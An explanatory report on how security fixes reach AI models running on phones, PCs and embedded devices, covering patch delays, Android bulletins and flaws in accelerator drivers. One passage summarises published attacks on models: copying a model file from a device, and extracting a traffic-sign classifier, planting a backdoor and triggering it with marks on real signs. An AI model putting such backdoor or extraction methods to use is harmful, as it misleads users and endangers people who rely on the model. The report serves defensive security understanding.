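# Security patching and protection of AI models across different edge devices

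## The parts of an on-device AI system and who maintains them

On-device AI means running a trained model on the machine where people use it, instead of sending their data to a data centre. These machines, called edge devices, include phones, laptops, cameras, cars and industrial controllers. A phone that summarises a recording in airplane mode runs its model this way, as does a factory camera that spots faulty parts. Personal data stays on the device, answers come faster, and the feature works without a network.

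Local models are harder to keep secure than models in the cloud. When somebody finds a flaw in a cloud service, the operator fixes its own servers and protects every customer at once. On an edge device, the model runs on software from several companies with different release schedules, and a fix protects users only once it reaches their devices. Security researchers call a known flaw an n-day vulnerability when a fix exists but has not reached a given device. Two phones can run the same AI feature on the same model while one has every fix and the other has several n-day vulnerabilities in the underlying software. Each phone's owner also has a copy of the model, which may have cost its developer a lot to train.

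### One photo through the layers

*SoK*, a review of security research on mobile AI by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), divides an on-device system into four layers: input handling, the model file, the runtime and the isolated hardware. In one example, the user of a skin cancer app photographs a mole, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) on the phone returns a melanoma prediction and a referral to a dermatologist.

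The photo goes first through input handling. A phone camera produces millions of pixels, while a classifier typically takes a small grid of fixed size, with colour values on a set scale. The app shrinks the picture and rescales the colours, partly with its own code and partly with operating system libraries. The result is a tensor, an array of numbers in the shape the model requires. Mistakes in this step spoil the diagnosis even when the model is sound. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers inserted malicious code into this step of real Android apps and degraded the results without changing the model.

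The model file stores the trained model. It contains the weights (the numbers learned in training), the computation graph (the operations applied to the input, in order) and often other data, such as the list of labels. Common formats are .tflite, .mlmodel and .gguf. Developers usually shrink the file by quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits. Chips support different number formats and operations, so one model often exists as several model variants, each converted, quantized or compiled for a particular kind of hardware.

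The inference runtime is the software that loads the model file and executes it. Examples are Google's LiteRT, Apple's Core ML, Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and the open-source llama.cpp. The runtime reserves memory, reads the model's graph of operations and sends each operation to a processor that can perform it. This may be the main processor, the graphics processor (GPU) or the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip block that runs neural networks quickly and with little power. If the NPU doesn't support an operation, the runtime can often use the main processor instead, so two phones may use different processors to analyze the same photo.

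To use the GPU or NPU, the runtime has to go through a driver, which is privileged operating-system code that lets programs use a hardware component. For patching, it makes more sense to count the driver separately from the runtime, because a different company usually writes it and it has far more power over the device than the app does. Huang and colleagues instead treat accelerators as part of the runtime layer. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study that Google commissioned, describes known weaknesses in GPUs and NPUs, from side channels that leak data to malware that exploits the vendors' own software. A driver flaw threatens much more than the diagnosis, because malware in an unrelated app can often call the same driver and use a serious flaw to take control of the whole phone.

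Many apps never use the isolated hardware layer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that hardware separates from the rest, so the main operating system cannot read or change the code and data inside. Inference can run inside the TEE, outside it, or partly in each. Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted TEE-backed inference system that developers can use without extra work, so the skin app would most likely keep both its weights and the user's photo in ordinary memory. Newer Android phones can also isolate a whole virtual machine from the main system with a mechanism called pKVM. Gizbot reports that Google requires pKVM support for Gemini Intelligence, its latest set of phone AI features.

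Isolated hardware also makes attestation possible. An attestation is a signed statement from a device's hardware about which software the device is running, and a remote party can check the signature. A company could ask for one before sending a valuable model to a phone.

### Models that ship on devices

An image classifier may take up only a few megabytes, but the language models that phone and PC companies now build into their systems are far larger. According to Google (2026), its model for Android phones, Gemini Nano, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026. The newest generation, Gemini Nano 4, builds on Gemma 4, a family of open models (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*). *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026) names four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables as the first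 phones to have it.

Gemma 4 comes in two sizes for phones, E2B and E4B. The "E" stands for "effective" parameters, where a parameter is one learned number. E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters out of 5.1 billion in total, and E4B has 4.5 billion out of 8 billion, according to the copy of Google's model card in FriendliAI's *Models Overview*. The remaining parameters are in large lookup tables, which take up space but need little computation.

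Quantization largely determines whether such a model fits on a phone. Google estimates that E2B needs 11.4 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, 5.7 GB at 8 bits and 2.9 GB at 4 bits. A mobile version, which stores some layers at 2 bits, needs 1.1 GB. E4B needs between 2.5 GB and 17.9 GB, depending on quantization.

Google's *Gemma 4* lists file sizes of 2.58 GB for E2B and 3.65 GB for E4B, and gives speeds on Android, iPhone, Windows, Mac and the Raspberry Pi 5, a small Linux computer. Using only the main processor, E2B produced 47 tokens (word fragments) a second on a Galaxy S26 Ultra and 8 on the Raspberry Pi. The model can need less memory than its file size because the runtime keeps the main weights in memory and maps the lookup tables from storage, according to LiteRT Community's *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm*.

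Apple's 2026 generation has two local models, AFM 3 Core with 3 billion parameters and AFM 3 Core Advanced with 20 billion. The larger model activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. The device keeps the full model in flash storage and loads the parts it needs. According to MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026), the larger model handles Siri's more expressive voices and improved dictation on the iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone Air.

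Microsoft is replacing Phi Silica (3.8 billion parameters), its main local model for Windows, with Aion Instruct (2.3 billion). *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) gave late November 2026 as the start of the rollout to Windows testers and late January as the target for everyone else. A much smaller model, Mu, turns plain-language requests into changes in the Windows settings. It has 330 million parameters (The Decoder, *Microsoft has introduced an AI agent to the Windows settings menu*) and runs entirely on the NPU (Microsoft, *Introducing Mu language model and how it enabled the agent in Windows*, 2025).

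### Who writes each part and who can repair it

An Android phone can hold two kinds of model, and fixes reach them by different routes. Gemini Nano is part of AICore, an Android system service, and apps share one copy instead of each bringing their own, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Google staff. AICore installs new versions in the background. It keeps the old version for up to three days so the phone can return to it if the new one fails, according to Google's *About Android AICore*.

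The skin app includes its own model file and often its own copy of the runtime. Google can patch LiteRT, but the copy inside the app doesn't change until the app's developer releases an update. One phone may therefore have both a current runtime and a two-year-old one.

Copilot+ PCs are Windows machines with a fast NPU. Microsoft updates their built-in models, runtimes and hardware-specific layers through Windows Update, separately from the main Windows releases, according to its *Windows Copilot+ AI components*. The packages still vary by hardware, with separate Phi Silica packages for PCs with Qualcomm, Intel and AMD chips.

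Two kinds of company matter besides the authors of apps and operating systems. The device maker sells the finished device and ships its firmware, the low-level software that comes with it. The chip vendor designs the main processor and supplies its drivers. The usual division of labour looks like this, though individual products vary:

| Device | Part | Who writes it | Who can fix it on the device | How the fix arrives |
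|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | An app's input code and model file | App developer | App developer | App update |
| Android phone | Gemini Nano | Google | Google | System service (AICore) |
| Android phone | Runtime | Google, for LiteRT | Google for a shared copy, app developer for a copy inside an app | System service or app update |
| Android phone | GPU and NPU drivers | Chip vendor or GPU designer | Device maker, with code from the chip vendor | Firmware |
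| Android phone | TEE software | Chip vendor or specialist supplier | Device maker | Firmware |
| Apple phone | An app's input code and model file | App developer | App developer | App update |
| Apple phone | Apple's own models | Apple, in collaboration with Google | Apple | System update |
| Apple phone | Core ML, drivers and isolated hardware | Apple | Apple | System update, including firmware |
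| Windows PC with NPU | An app's input code and model file | App developer | App developer | App update |
| Windows PC with NPU | Built-in models | Microsoft | Microsoft | Windows Update |
| Windows PC with NPU | Runtime | Microsoft, for ONNX Runtime | Microsoft for a shared copy, app developer for a copy inside an app | Windows Update or app update |
| Windows PC with NPU | GPU and NPU drivers | Chip vendor | Chip vendor, sometimes through the PC maker | Windows Update or the vendor's installer |
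| Windows PC with NPU | Isolated hardware and its firmware | Microsoft, chip vendor and PC maker | Each company for its own part | Windows Update or firmware |
| Embedded Linux camera | Input code and model file | Camera maker or software supplier | Camera maker | Firmware |
| Embedded Linux camera | Runtime | Open-source project or chip vendor | Camera maker | Firmware |
| Embedded Linux camera | NPU driver | Chip vendor | Camera maker, with code from the chip vendor | Firmware, or no route once the vendor drops the chip |
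| Embedded Linux camera | TEE software, if any | Chip vendor or open-source project | Camera maker | Firmware, or no route |

Apple comes closest to controlling the whole chain. For a built-in feature such as dictation, it ships the model, the runtime, the driver and the chip, and it can patch any of the software without waiting for another company's release. A third-party app adds its developer to the chain.

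When the skin app runs on an Android phone with a MediaTek processor and an Arm-designed GPU, five companies have to keep the software behind its diagnosis up to date: the app's developer, Google, Arm, MediaTek and the device maker. No single flaw requires all five to act, but a flaw in the GPU driver requires three. Arm writes the fix, MediaTek integrates it, and then the device maker builds and sends out new firmware, and each handover can add delay.

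Suppliers can differ even between phones of the same brand. 9to5Google's *Gemini Intelligence and Gemini Nano 4 launch with Galaxy Z Fold 8* reported that Samsung launched the Galaxy Z Fold 8 and Flip 8 together, both with Gemini Nano 4, but that the Fold has a Qualcomm processor and the Flip has Samsung's own Exynos. The two phones therefore run the same model on drivers from different suppliers, and a flaw in one phone's driver may be absent from the other.

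All of the camera's software arrives in one firmware file from the camera maker. The maker typically assembled that file from a software kit provided by the chip vendor, and may be unable to repair the driver on its own. Once the maker stops issuing firmware, most owners cannot get a fix for any of the parts.

A single-company chain has its own risks. NCC Group warns that customers of a closed system depend on one vendor's security practices and can do little if that vendor is slow. It also warns that a uniform system gives attackers one large target. It cites the backdoor that somebody inserted into the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024, which did less damage because Linux distributions used different versions of the tool. NCC Group had not yet seen these problems in AI products when it wrote. A short chain still seems clearly better for getting a finished fix onto a device, provided that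 the company keeps working on the product.

### Attackers who control the input, the file or the execution

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by the part of the system they can access. An input-level attacker controls only what the model receives, for instance a picture altered too subtly for a person to notice. A model-level attacker can read or change the model file, to copy the model or make it give wrong answers. An execution-level attacker observes or interferes with the model while it runs, by reading memory or measuring traces such as power use.

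Owning the device makes attacks on the file and on its execution much easier, partly because the owner has no alarm to avoid and no time limit. Anyone can install the skin app on their own phone, unpack it and look for a file that ends in .tflite. If the developer has encrypted the file, the app still has to decrypt it before use, and an owner with the right tools can then copy it from memory.

Attacks are harder on someone else's phone because Android and iOS keep each app's private files away from other apps. The attacker has to persuade the victim to install a doctored copy of the app or find a flaw that breaks this separation, for example in an unpatched driver. Huang and colleagues therefore call execution-level attacks practical on the attacker's own equipment, but say they require much stronger assumptions when the target is another user's live session or the isolated hardware.

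They also judge input-level attacks less practical because users normally control the model's input. That is reasonable for a person photographing their own skin, but it seems too optimistic for a car or a street camera, since anybody can put an object in front of the lens, and for a language model that summarises email from strangers. An attacker can also use their own device to prepare an attack on other people's. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts a traffic-sign model, plants a backdoor in it, puts it back into the system and then triggers the backdoor with marks on real signs.

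### Protecting the user and protecting the model's owner

Security work on these systems has two separate aims. The first is to protect the user from a compromised device, so that the diagnosis comes from the model the developer shipped and the photo stays private. The second is to protect the model's owner from the user, who might copy the weights or remove restrictions.

Patches protect users well, because users generally want them, but patches do much less to prevent model extraction. Someone who wants to extract a model can decline the update or buy an old phone with a known flaw. The model's owner therefore has reason to want attestation, which can keep the model off insecure phones, and isolated hardware, which can keep the weights out of the phone owner's reach.

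The aims of preventing tampering and preventing copying can also conflict. Encryption that stops a user from copying a model makes it harder for an independent researcher to check whether somebody has tampered with it. For some models, preventing copying hardly matters. Google releases Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so its weights contain no secret to steal, but a user of an app built on Gemma 4 still needs to know that the copy on the phone is the one the developer meant to ship.

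## How a security fix reaches a device, and how long it takes

An Android fix usually passes from Google or a chip vendor to the device maker, and sometimes to a mobile carrier, before the phone's owner can install it. The patch gap is the time between when the code's maintainer makes a fix available and when a given device installs it. Researchers have mostly measured the middle of this period, from Google's public announcement to the device maker's release of new firmware, so the full gap is longer than their figures.

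### Android's route, step by step

A researcher who finds a flaw in the Arm GPU driver of a phone that runs the skin cancer app can report it to Google's Android security team through a web form open to anyone. The team also learns of flaws from academic papers, open-source projects and device makers, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Security updates and resources*, Google's guide to the process. The team decides how severe the flaw is and which component contains it. The component determines who writes the fix, whom Google notifies and how the fix reaches users.

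Google rates a flaw's severity partly by where the attacker starts. A flaw that lets an attacker run code in the kernel (the core of the operating system, where most drivers run) is Critical if it can be exploited remotely, and High if the attacker first needs a malicious app on the phone. The same goes for flaws that let an attacker run code on the GPU or the machine-learning processor. Many driver flaws are therefore rated High, even when they let an app take over the whole phone.

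Arm writes the fix for its driver and passes it to MediaTek and the device makers. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2026) for March says Google also tells its partners about every issue at least a month before publication. The notice gives them time to merge and test the fixes before attackers can read about the flaws.

The public bulletin normally comes out on the first Monday of the month. For its own code, Google links to the corrected source. For closed code from a chip vendor, Google gives little more than an identifier and a severity rating, and refers readers to the vendor. The bulletin's list of flaws can change after publication. Google published the March 2026 bulletin on 2 March and was still revising the list on 28 May.

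A chip vendor's fix can be ready well before it appears in a security bulletin. In May 2025 Qualcomm sent phone makers patches for three flaws that attackers may already have been using. SecurityWeek reported that Google's June bulletin left them out and its July bulletin was empty, so fixes did not appear there until August. Phone makers could have shipped Qualcomm's patches in the meantime, but they could claim a phone was up to date without them.

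The device maker then merges the patches into its own version of Android, runs compatibility tests and builds the firmware. This is a big job for a company with many products. *50 Shades of Support*, a 2024 conference paper by Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, counted about 1,400 Samsung models, sold in 97 countries and through 109 carriers. It estimated that Samsung had to prepare and test roughly 20,000 variations of each security update.

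Carriers approve the firmware for phones sold under their own brands, and Google's Pixel phones also go through carrier testing. Carrier involvement seems to add little delay. Among Samsung phones on monthly updates, Acar and colleagues found an average delay of 29 days for carrier models and 26 days for the others.

Finally, the phone downloads the update and the owner installs it, which usually requires a restart. An owner who keeps postponing the restart can delay the fix by weeks.

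### What a security patch level covers

Android phones show a date in their settings called the security patch level. The maker writes this date into the firmware to indicate which security bulletins it says it has applied. Most bulletins list two dates. The one ending in -01 is the partial level, which covers Android code that all devices share. The one ending in -05 is the complete level, which also covers the kernel and the chip vendors' components. Google offers both so that makers can ship fixes for the shared code sooner.

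The difference between the two levels matters a lot for AI features. The March 2026 bulletin lists 46 flaws under the partial level and another 64 under the complete level. Those 64 include seven in GPU components from Arm and Imagination Technologies. Another eight, five of them rated Critical, are in pKVM, the isolation mechanism that Google requires for Gemini Intelligence. A phone that shows the partial level, 2026-03-01, may have none of these fixes.

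A phone on a partial patch level lacks the driver fixes from that bulletin. It should get them with the next level, because even a partial level must include everything from earlier bulletins. Acar and colleagues found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used partial levels, while Google used complete ones. Driver fixes on phones from those three makers could therefore arrive one bulletin later than the patch date in the settings suggests.

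Device makers and chip vendors publish their own security bulletins, and a maker can declare the latest patch level without fixing the additional flaws listed in those bulletins. The patch level date also doesn't cover software inside apps, such as the skin app's copy of LiteRT.

Google now describes the patch level as "coarse" and "monolithic". The Android Developers Blog's *Introducing the AndroidX Security State Libraries* (2026) announced code that lets an app check each component separately and see whether a fix is waiting to be installed. Google intends it for banking and healthcare apps and for companies that manage their employees' phones.

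### What Google can deliver centrally

Google can send some fixes to phones without going through the device maker or the carrier. Project Mainline, which began with Android 10, turned parts of the operating system into modules that Google updates through its Play services. Acar and colleagues counted 25 such modules.

In the March 2026 bulletin, 11 of the 110 flaws were in Mainline modules. One of them was the most serious in the bulletin, a media codec flaw that could let a remote attacker run code without any action by the user. Mainline is thus more useful than its share of the flaws suggests, but it covered none of the kernel or driver flaws.

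Chip vendors and device makers used to maintain their own modified kernels, and each had to merge every kernel fix separately. With the Generic Kernel Image, Google builds one common kernel for each version, and the vendors' drivers load as separate modules. This makes kernel fixes much easier to integrate, but device makers still deliver them in their firmware.

A phone can also use the common kernel but run an old release of it. GrapheneOS is a security-focused operating system based on Android, mainly for Pixel phones. In November 2023, according to its text on TechSpot, it ran the latest release of the common kernel on the Pixel 6 and 7, while Google's system for the same phones used a release from December 2022 with a few later patches. Google moved to new kernel releases only in its quarterly updates, after long testing.

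Google cannot fix GPU and NPU drivers by itself through either mechanism. Those fixes take the slow route, which is unfortunate because researchers find many flaws in these drivers.

### Measured delays, 2014 to 2023

Acar and colleagues collected about 367,000 official update records, dated 2014 to 2023, for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. For each record, they compared the date of the patch level with the date the maker released firmware containing it. About 97% of the records are Samsung's, because Samsung publishes a separate history for every combination of model and country or carrier. The evidence is therefore much stronger for Samsung than for the other makers.

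The delay depended heavily on the type of support. Samsung typically gave its more expensive phones monthly updates at first, then moved them to quarterly and later twice-yearly updates as they aged. The paper's introduction gives typical delays of 24 days for monthly support, 41 for quarterly and 63 for twice-yearly, while its detailed Samsung averages are 25, 42 and 62. Some models waited as long as 300 days while Samsung still listed them as supported.

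These figures measure how late a patch level was, but phones on quarterly support also skipped some levels entirely. Samsung phones received an average of 33 updates over the whole period of monthly support, nine over the period of quarterly support and four over the period of twice-yearly support.

Xiaomi and Oppo had short average delays of 32 and 35 days, but the average Xiaomi device received only three security updates in the data and the average Oppo device eight. Google's Pixel phones got every monthly update without delay. Google had only 20 devices to support and wrote most of the code, so its record is more of a best case than a fair comparison.

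The number of updates and their delay also varied by country. In the five countries with the most updates, including Luxembourg and India, Samsung phones on monthly support received about 38 updates, each roughly 20 days late. In Jamaica, Ecuador and three other Latin American and Caribbean countries, they received 15 to 17 updates, roughly 50 days late, over almost the same number of years.

Updates could vary even between versions of the same phone. Samsung listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 for monthly updates, and most versions received them, but four versions for US carriers had received none for almost ten months. The researchers matched those phones to 142 known flaws, six of them critical.

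Nobody seems to have published a study of this scale since. The data end before makers promised longer support and before Google changed its bulletin calendar in 2025, so the averages are best treated as historical.

They are still useful for working out what a mixed set of phones implies. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 phones running the same AI feature. A driver fix reaches 400 of them after 24 days, 300 after 41 days and 200 after 63 days. The other 100 never get it. The mean delay for the 900 supported phones is:

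(400 × 24 + 300 × 41 + 200 × 63) / 900 ≈ 38 days

The remaining 100 phones are unsupported, so their exposure has no end date and an average for the whole fleet would not be meaningful. Total exposure is a better measure. The supported phones accumulate 34,500 phone-days of exposure to this flaw, while the 100 unsupported phones accumulate 36,500 in the first year alone. Replacing or disconnecting the unsupported phones would therefore reduce this fleet's exposure more than speeding up the monthly updates.

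### After support ends, and how long support lasts

The number of known flaws on a phone grows quickly once it stops receiving updates. Acar and colleagues estimated that a device would have 76 known flaws in the first three months after its last update, 382 after two years and about 600 after five. Roughly 50 of them would be critical. An attacker could exploit 89% of the flaws without any action by the user, and 27% over a network.

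The researchers got these numbers by matching each phone's Android version and chip with public lists of flaws. They did not attack the phones, and some of the flaws may be hard to exploit on a particular model. Still, the estimate leaves little doubt that a phone becomes unsafe for sensitive work fairly soon after its updates stop.

Makers have lengthened their promises since then. The older Pixels in the study had three years of monthly updates, while Google promised seven years for the Pixel 8 in 2023 and Samsung did the same for the Galaxy S24 in 2024. Cheaper phones often get less. Some governments now also set legal minimums. Support on the main kinds of edge device works roughly as follows:

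| Device | Length of support | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8 and later | Seven years | Google |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 and later flagship phones | Seven years | Samsung, with code from Google and chip vendors |
| iPhone | Apple stated a minimum of five years for the iPhone 15 Pro Max, and usually provides more | Apple |
| Windows 11 PC | 24 months for each yearly version of Home and Pro, 36 months for Enterprise and Education | Microsoft, with drivers from chip vendors |
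| Product built on an Nvidia Jetson board | As long as Nvidia maintains the board's software and the device maker keeps issuing firmware | Nvidia and the device maker |

These periods generally start when the product first goes on sale. Somebody who buys a two-year-old model with seven years of support gets five.

Apple has the simplest route. It releases an iOS update to supported iPhones everywhere at about the same time, with no separate patch level for the hardware. Apple often supports phones for longer than its stated minimum. For example, the iPhone XS from 2018 could still run the major iOS version that Apple released in 2024.

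Microsoft publishes Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month and sends them directly to PCs of every brand. To keep receiving them, owners have to move to newer versions of Windows. The first Copilot+ PCs went on sale in 2024 with version 24H2, and Microsoft stopped updating the Home and Pro editions of that version in October 2026. Moving to the next version is free, but a business that stays on the old one to keep an old application working also loses the security fixes.

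Jetson boards are small computers with an Nvidia GPU that companies build into cameras, robots and industrial machines. Nvidia supplies their software as a package called JetPack, which includes a version of Ubuntu Linux, the drivers and the AI libraries. The last version for the original Jetson Nano is JetPack 4, which uses Ubuntu 18.04. Standard support for Ubuntu 18.04 ended in 2023, but a factory may run a camera built on that board for ten years or more.

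A long support period doesn't mean fast updates. The neglected Galaxy Z Fold3 phones were officially on Samsung's most frequent schedule.

### The quarterly calendar and the argument over private notice

For ten years, Google published a monthly list of fixed Android flaws. In July 2025, the list was empty for the first time in 120 bulletins. The August list had six flaws, and the September list had 119. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) attributes the change to a new Google policy called the Risk-Based Update System.

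Under Google's policy, the monthly Android security bulletins cover only high-risk flaws, mainly those that attackers already use or that form part of a known chain of attacks. Fixes for other flaws wait for a larger quarterly bulletin. The risk label is separate from the severity rating, so a fix for a Critical flaw can wait if Google sees no immediate danger. Android Enterprise Community's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025), Google's notice to business customers, scheduled the quarterly bulletins for March, June, September and December.

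The policy is meant to help device makers that can't keep up by giving them fewer fixes to merge in most months. A maker that updates its cheaper phones four times a year can time those updates to the large bulletins. Makers may also ship fixes before the bulletin appears.

GrapheneOS objects to the longer private notice of flaws. It says partners used to get about one month and now get up to three, and it would prefer three days. Android Authority notes that the private bulletin is available to tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies. The longer the details circulate, the more likely somebody is to leak them to attackers while nearly all phones remain unpatched.

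Google has not answered this objection directly. Its spokesperson told Android Authority that Android has strong built-in defences and that Google patches the highest-risk flaws first. The notice to business customers says the new calendar does not increase the risk from non-critical issues, because urgent fixes still come out every month. Those monthly fixes help against attacks that Google knows about, but if a flaw leaks and someone exploits it without Google noticing, Google would have no reason to release the fix sooner. Android Authority calls the danger hypothetical, and none of these sources describes an actual leak.

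Even without a leak, the longer notice adds to the patch gap. GrapheneOS says that the fixes for the December 2025 bulletin were final on 25 September, and it offered them to its users that day. The bulletin was due 67 days later. If a maker waited for the bulletin and then took 24 days to ship the fixes, its customers got them 91 days after they were ready. If it took 63 days, they waited 130 days. Acar and colleagues measured delays only from the patch level's date, so a new study using their method would leave out the wait before that date.

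Shipping a fix early protects the phones that get it but can expose others. Attackers can compare the old and new firmware to see what changed, and GrapheneOS says members of its community have already done this. A fix on one maker's phones may therefore reveal a flaw that is still unpatched on another's. A company with 20,000 variations to test would need more than three days, but a three-month delay seems hard to justify when the fixes are already final.

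### The 2026 bulletins

The quarterly pattern held until the autumn of 2026. Google fixed 180 flaws in September. *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新* (2026), from the Japanese software site 窓の杜, still described that update as one of the year's four large ones. The October update was small, as expected, and fixed 25 flaws. It had only a partial patch level, according to 窓の杜's *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開* (2026), so it contained no new fixes at the level that normally covers chip vendors' drivers.

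Google fixed 216 flaws in November, almost nine times as many as in October, although November's update should also have been small. The partial level had 119 of them and the complete level had 97, including flaws in components from Arm, Imagination, MediaTek, Unisoc and Qualcomm, as Jornal 24 Horas' *Google corrige 216 falhas de segurança no Android em atualização* (2026) reported. The worst could let an attacker run code remotely without any action by the user.

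The December bulletin listed only 21 flaws, according to 窓の杜's *2026年12月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、ユーザー操作不要の権限昇格脆弱性などに対処* (2026), although the 2025 calendar had marked December as a large month. The large bulletin seems to have come a month early, probably because Google moved the Android release that goes with it. *Android 17 QPR2 Arrives Early With Critical Fixes* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in mid-November that Pixel phones were already getting the second quarterly release of Android 17. It is unclear whether Google has changed the calendar permanently or made an exception.

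A device maker that had planned its quarterly update for December, as Google's notice advised, would leave its customers without November's 216 fixes for at least another month.

The small December number is also a little misleading, because Google separately listed 85 flaws that Android 17 QPR2 fixes, one critical and 84 of high severity, according to CyberSec24's *Android December Update Fixes 85 Security Flaws* (2026). Phones get those fixes by updating to the new release, so a phone whose maker is slow to ship new releases may wait much longer for them.

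### AI-found flaws and the makers' capacity

Google fixed 180 flaws in September 2026, up from 119 in September 2025, and November's total was even higher. GrapheneOS wrote in July 2026 that Google's staff now find the vast majority of Android and Chrome flaws, largely with AI. It described Google as "completely overwhelmed" and blamed both repeated job cuts and the number of discoveries.

GrapheneOS competes with Google's version of Android and has a long-running dispute with the company over updates, so its description of Google's internal troubles deserves some caution. The increase in flaws is clear, though, and extends beyond Android. 窓の杜 counted 1,329 flaws in Microsoft's December 2026 updates and 273 in one new version of Chrome.

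Finding more flaws improves security if the fixes reach users. Google can handle 273 fixes in Chrome because it builds the browser and sends it to users directly. On an Android phone, each additional fix may conflict with code that the device maker has changed, and the maker has to test the result on all its phone models. Makers bundle fixes into shared updates, but more fixes make each bundle larger and more likely to cause problems. AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws more than the delivery of fixes through makers and carriers.

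Older versions of Android add to the work, because a fix written for Android 17 often has to be changed, or backported, before it works on Android 14. Google used to backport most High and Critical fixes to roughly the last three yearly versions. According to GrapheneOS, Google has told device makers that it will stop doing this for most flaws. If its own staff discover a flaw, Google would backport the fix only if the flaw is Critical and Google considers it an imminent risk, and only to Android 16 and 17. It would still backport fixes for flaws that outsiders report to versions as old as Android 14.

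When CyberInsider published *GrapheneOS says Google will cut security backports for older Android releases*, Google had not documented this policy or answered questions about it. If GrapheneOS is right, the effect would be large, because Google's own staff now find most of the flaws. A device maker could write the missing backports itself or move its older phones to a new version of Android. Both are expensive, and makers have little reason to spend money on cheap phones they sold years ago.

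The patch level would also become less informative. CyberInsider points out that a phone on an older Android version could show a current patch date and still lack fixes that Google never adapted for that version. Two people could then use the same skin app on phones with the same patch date, but only the phone on Android 17, not the one on Android 14, would have the fixes for most newly found flaws in Android itself.

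## Security flaws in AI accelerator drivers and inference runtimes

Android restricts ordinary apps' access to most of the kernel, but it lets them use the GPU driver directly, and many phones also let them access the drivers of other accelerators. A flaw in one of these drivers can give a malicious app control of the whole phone. A flaw in an inference runtime usually gives an attacker only the permissions of the app that loaded the model. An attacker can use a runtime flaw to get into an app, then a driver flaw to take over the rest of the phone.

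### Why apps can reach the drivers

An app that plays video or runs a neural network exchanges large amounts of data with an accelerator many times a second. Android lets code inside the app send requests straight to the GPU driver, because sending each one through a separate system service would waste time and power on copying data and switching between programs. The driver gives the app and the accelerator access to the same memory, which avoids most of the copying.

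Linux file permissions and SELinux both control this access. File permissions determine which users may open a driver, while SELinux is stricter and limits each class of program to a list of allowed actions. Apps from Google Play belong to the "untrusted" class. On a typical phone with a Qualcomm chip, the rules let these apps directly open the GPU driver but not the driver for the digital signal processor (DSP), a chip block that handles sound and images efficiently. However, a system service can often open the DSP driver and pass the connection to an app. Qualcomm's NPU grew out of its DSP, and AI software on these phones reaches the NPU through the DSP driver.

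Shared memory complicates AI accelerator drivers because the driver must track which memory each program and accelerator is using and release it at the right time, even when several requests arrive at once. In a use-after-free flaw, the driver releases memory that part of the system is still using. The kernel may then store something else there, and an attacker who controls the new contents can change what the kernel does. In an out-of-bounds write, the driver writes past the end of the memory it reserved.

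Because the driver runs in the kernel, an attacker who exploits either kind of flaw may be able to read the skin app's photos, copy its model from ordinary memory and bypass Android's permission checks.

### The Arm Mali patch gap of 2022

In January 2022, Arm published an advisory about a flaw in its Mali GPU driver that attackers had exploited on the Pixel 6. Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, then examined the driver and found five more exploitable flaws in three weeks. One corrupted kernel memory, one revealed physical memory addresses, and three let an app keep reading and writing memory after the driver had returned it to the system (Beer, 2022).

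Arm fixed all five flaws in July and August 2022 and published the corrected source code. Project Zero published its descriptions of them between late August and mid-September. In November, every Mali device the team tested was still vulnerable, and no device maker had mentioned the flaws in a security bulletin. For about two months, attackers could read the fixes and the researchers' explanations while phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others remained open to attack.

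Google's Pixels were among the unpatched phones, although Google's researchers had found the flaws. The company said it was testing Arm's fix and would deliver it "in the coming weeks", according to Packet Storm's *Google Says Google Should Do A Better Job Of Patching Android Devices*. It also said other phone makers would have to include the fix to claim future patch levels.

### Known flaws in the drivers of 131 devices

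Google's review of attacks in 2023 attributed four of five full compromises of Android devices to flaws in GPU drivers. Google and Arm have since done a lot to secure those drivers. *The Doom of Device Drivers* (Maar, Draschbacher et al., USENIX Security 2025) examines whether attackers could use other drivers instead.

The study covers 493 firmware images for 131 devices that Samsung, Xiaomi, Asus, Realme, OnePlus, Oppo and Vivo released between October 2022 and December 2024. These makers account for more than 75% of the Android market. The sample is limited to recent devices because makers are more likely to update them, so older phones may well do worse.

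Maar and colleagues extracted the access rules from each image and found that an untrusted app could use 11 drivers besides the GPU drivers. A test app on 15 real devices confirmed the results. The Qualcomm DSP driver was the most widespread, reachable on 40% to 83% of devices, depending on the maker. Untrusted apps could also reach Samsung's NPU driver on 38% of the Samsung devices, and MediaTek's driver for its AI coprocessor on some phones. When apps couldn't reach a driver, it was usually because the phone didn't have the hardware.

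The researchers searched the public source code of seven drivers for changes described with terms such as "use-after-free", which attackers can also do, and checked the results by hand. Together with published bug reports, this gave them 50 flaws that chip vendors had already fixed in their own code. Of these, 16 were use-after-free or similar flaws, 9 were out-of-bounds writes, 14 leaked information and 11 had other effects, such as crashes. The DSP driver had 19 of the 50.

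To find devices that were missing security fixes, the researchers looked for the traces a fix usually leaves in the compiled driver, such as a new error message or an additional check. They did this for 21 of the 50 flaws, using partly automated tools and examining unclear cases by hand. They tested the newest firmware they could get for each device and counted only flaws that were already public when that firmware came out. At the time of the analysis in December 2024, 59.1% of the devices had at least one highly critical n-day flaw, meaning a use-after-free flaw or an out-of-bounds write, and 61.4% had a known flaw of any severity.

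| Maker | Firmware images | Devices with a highly critical known flaw | Devices with any known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 217 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Xiaomi | 231 | 67.3% | 71.4% |
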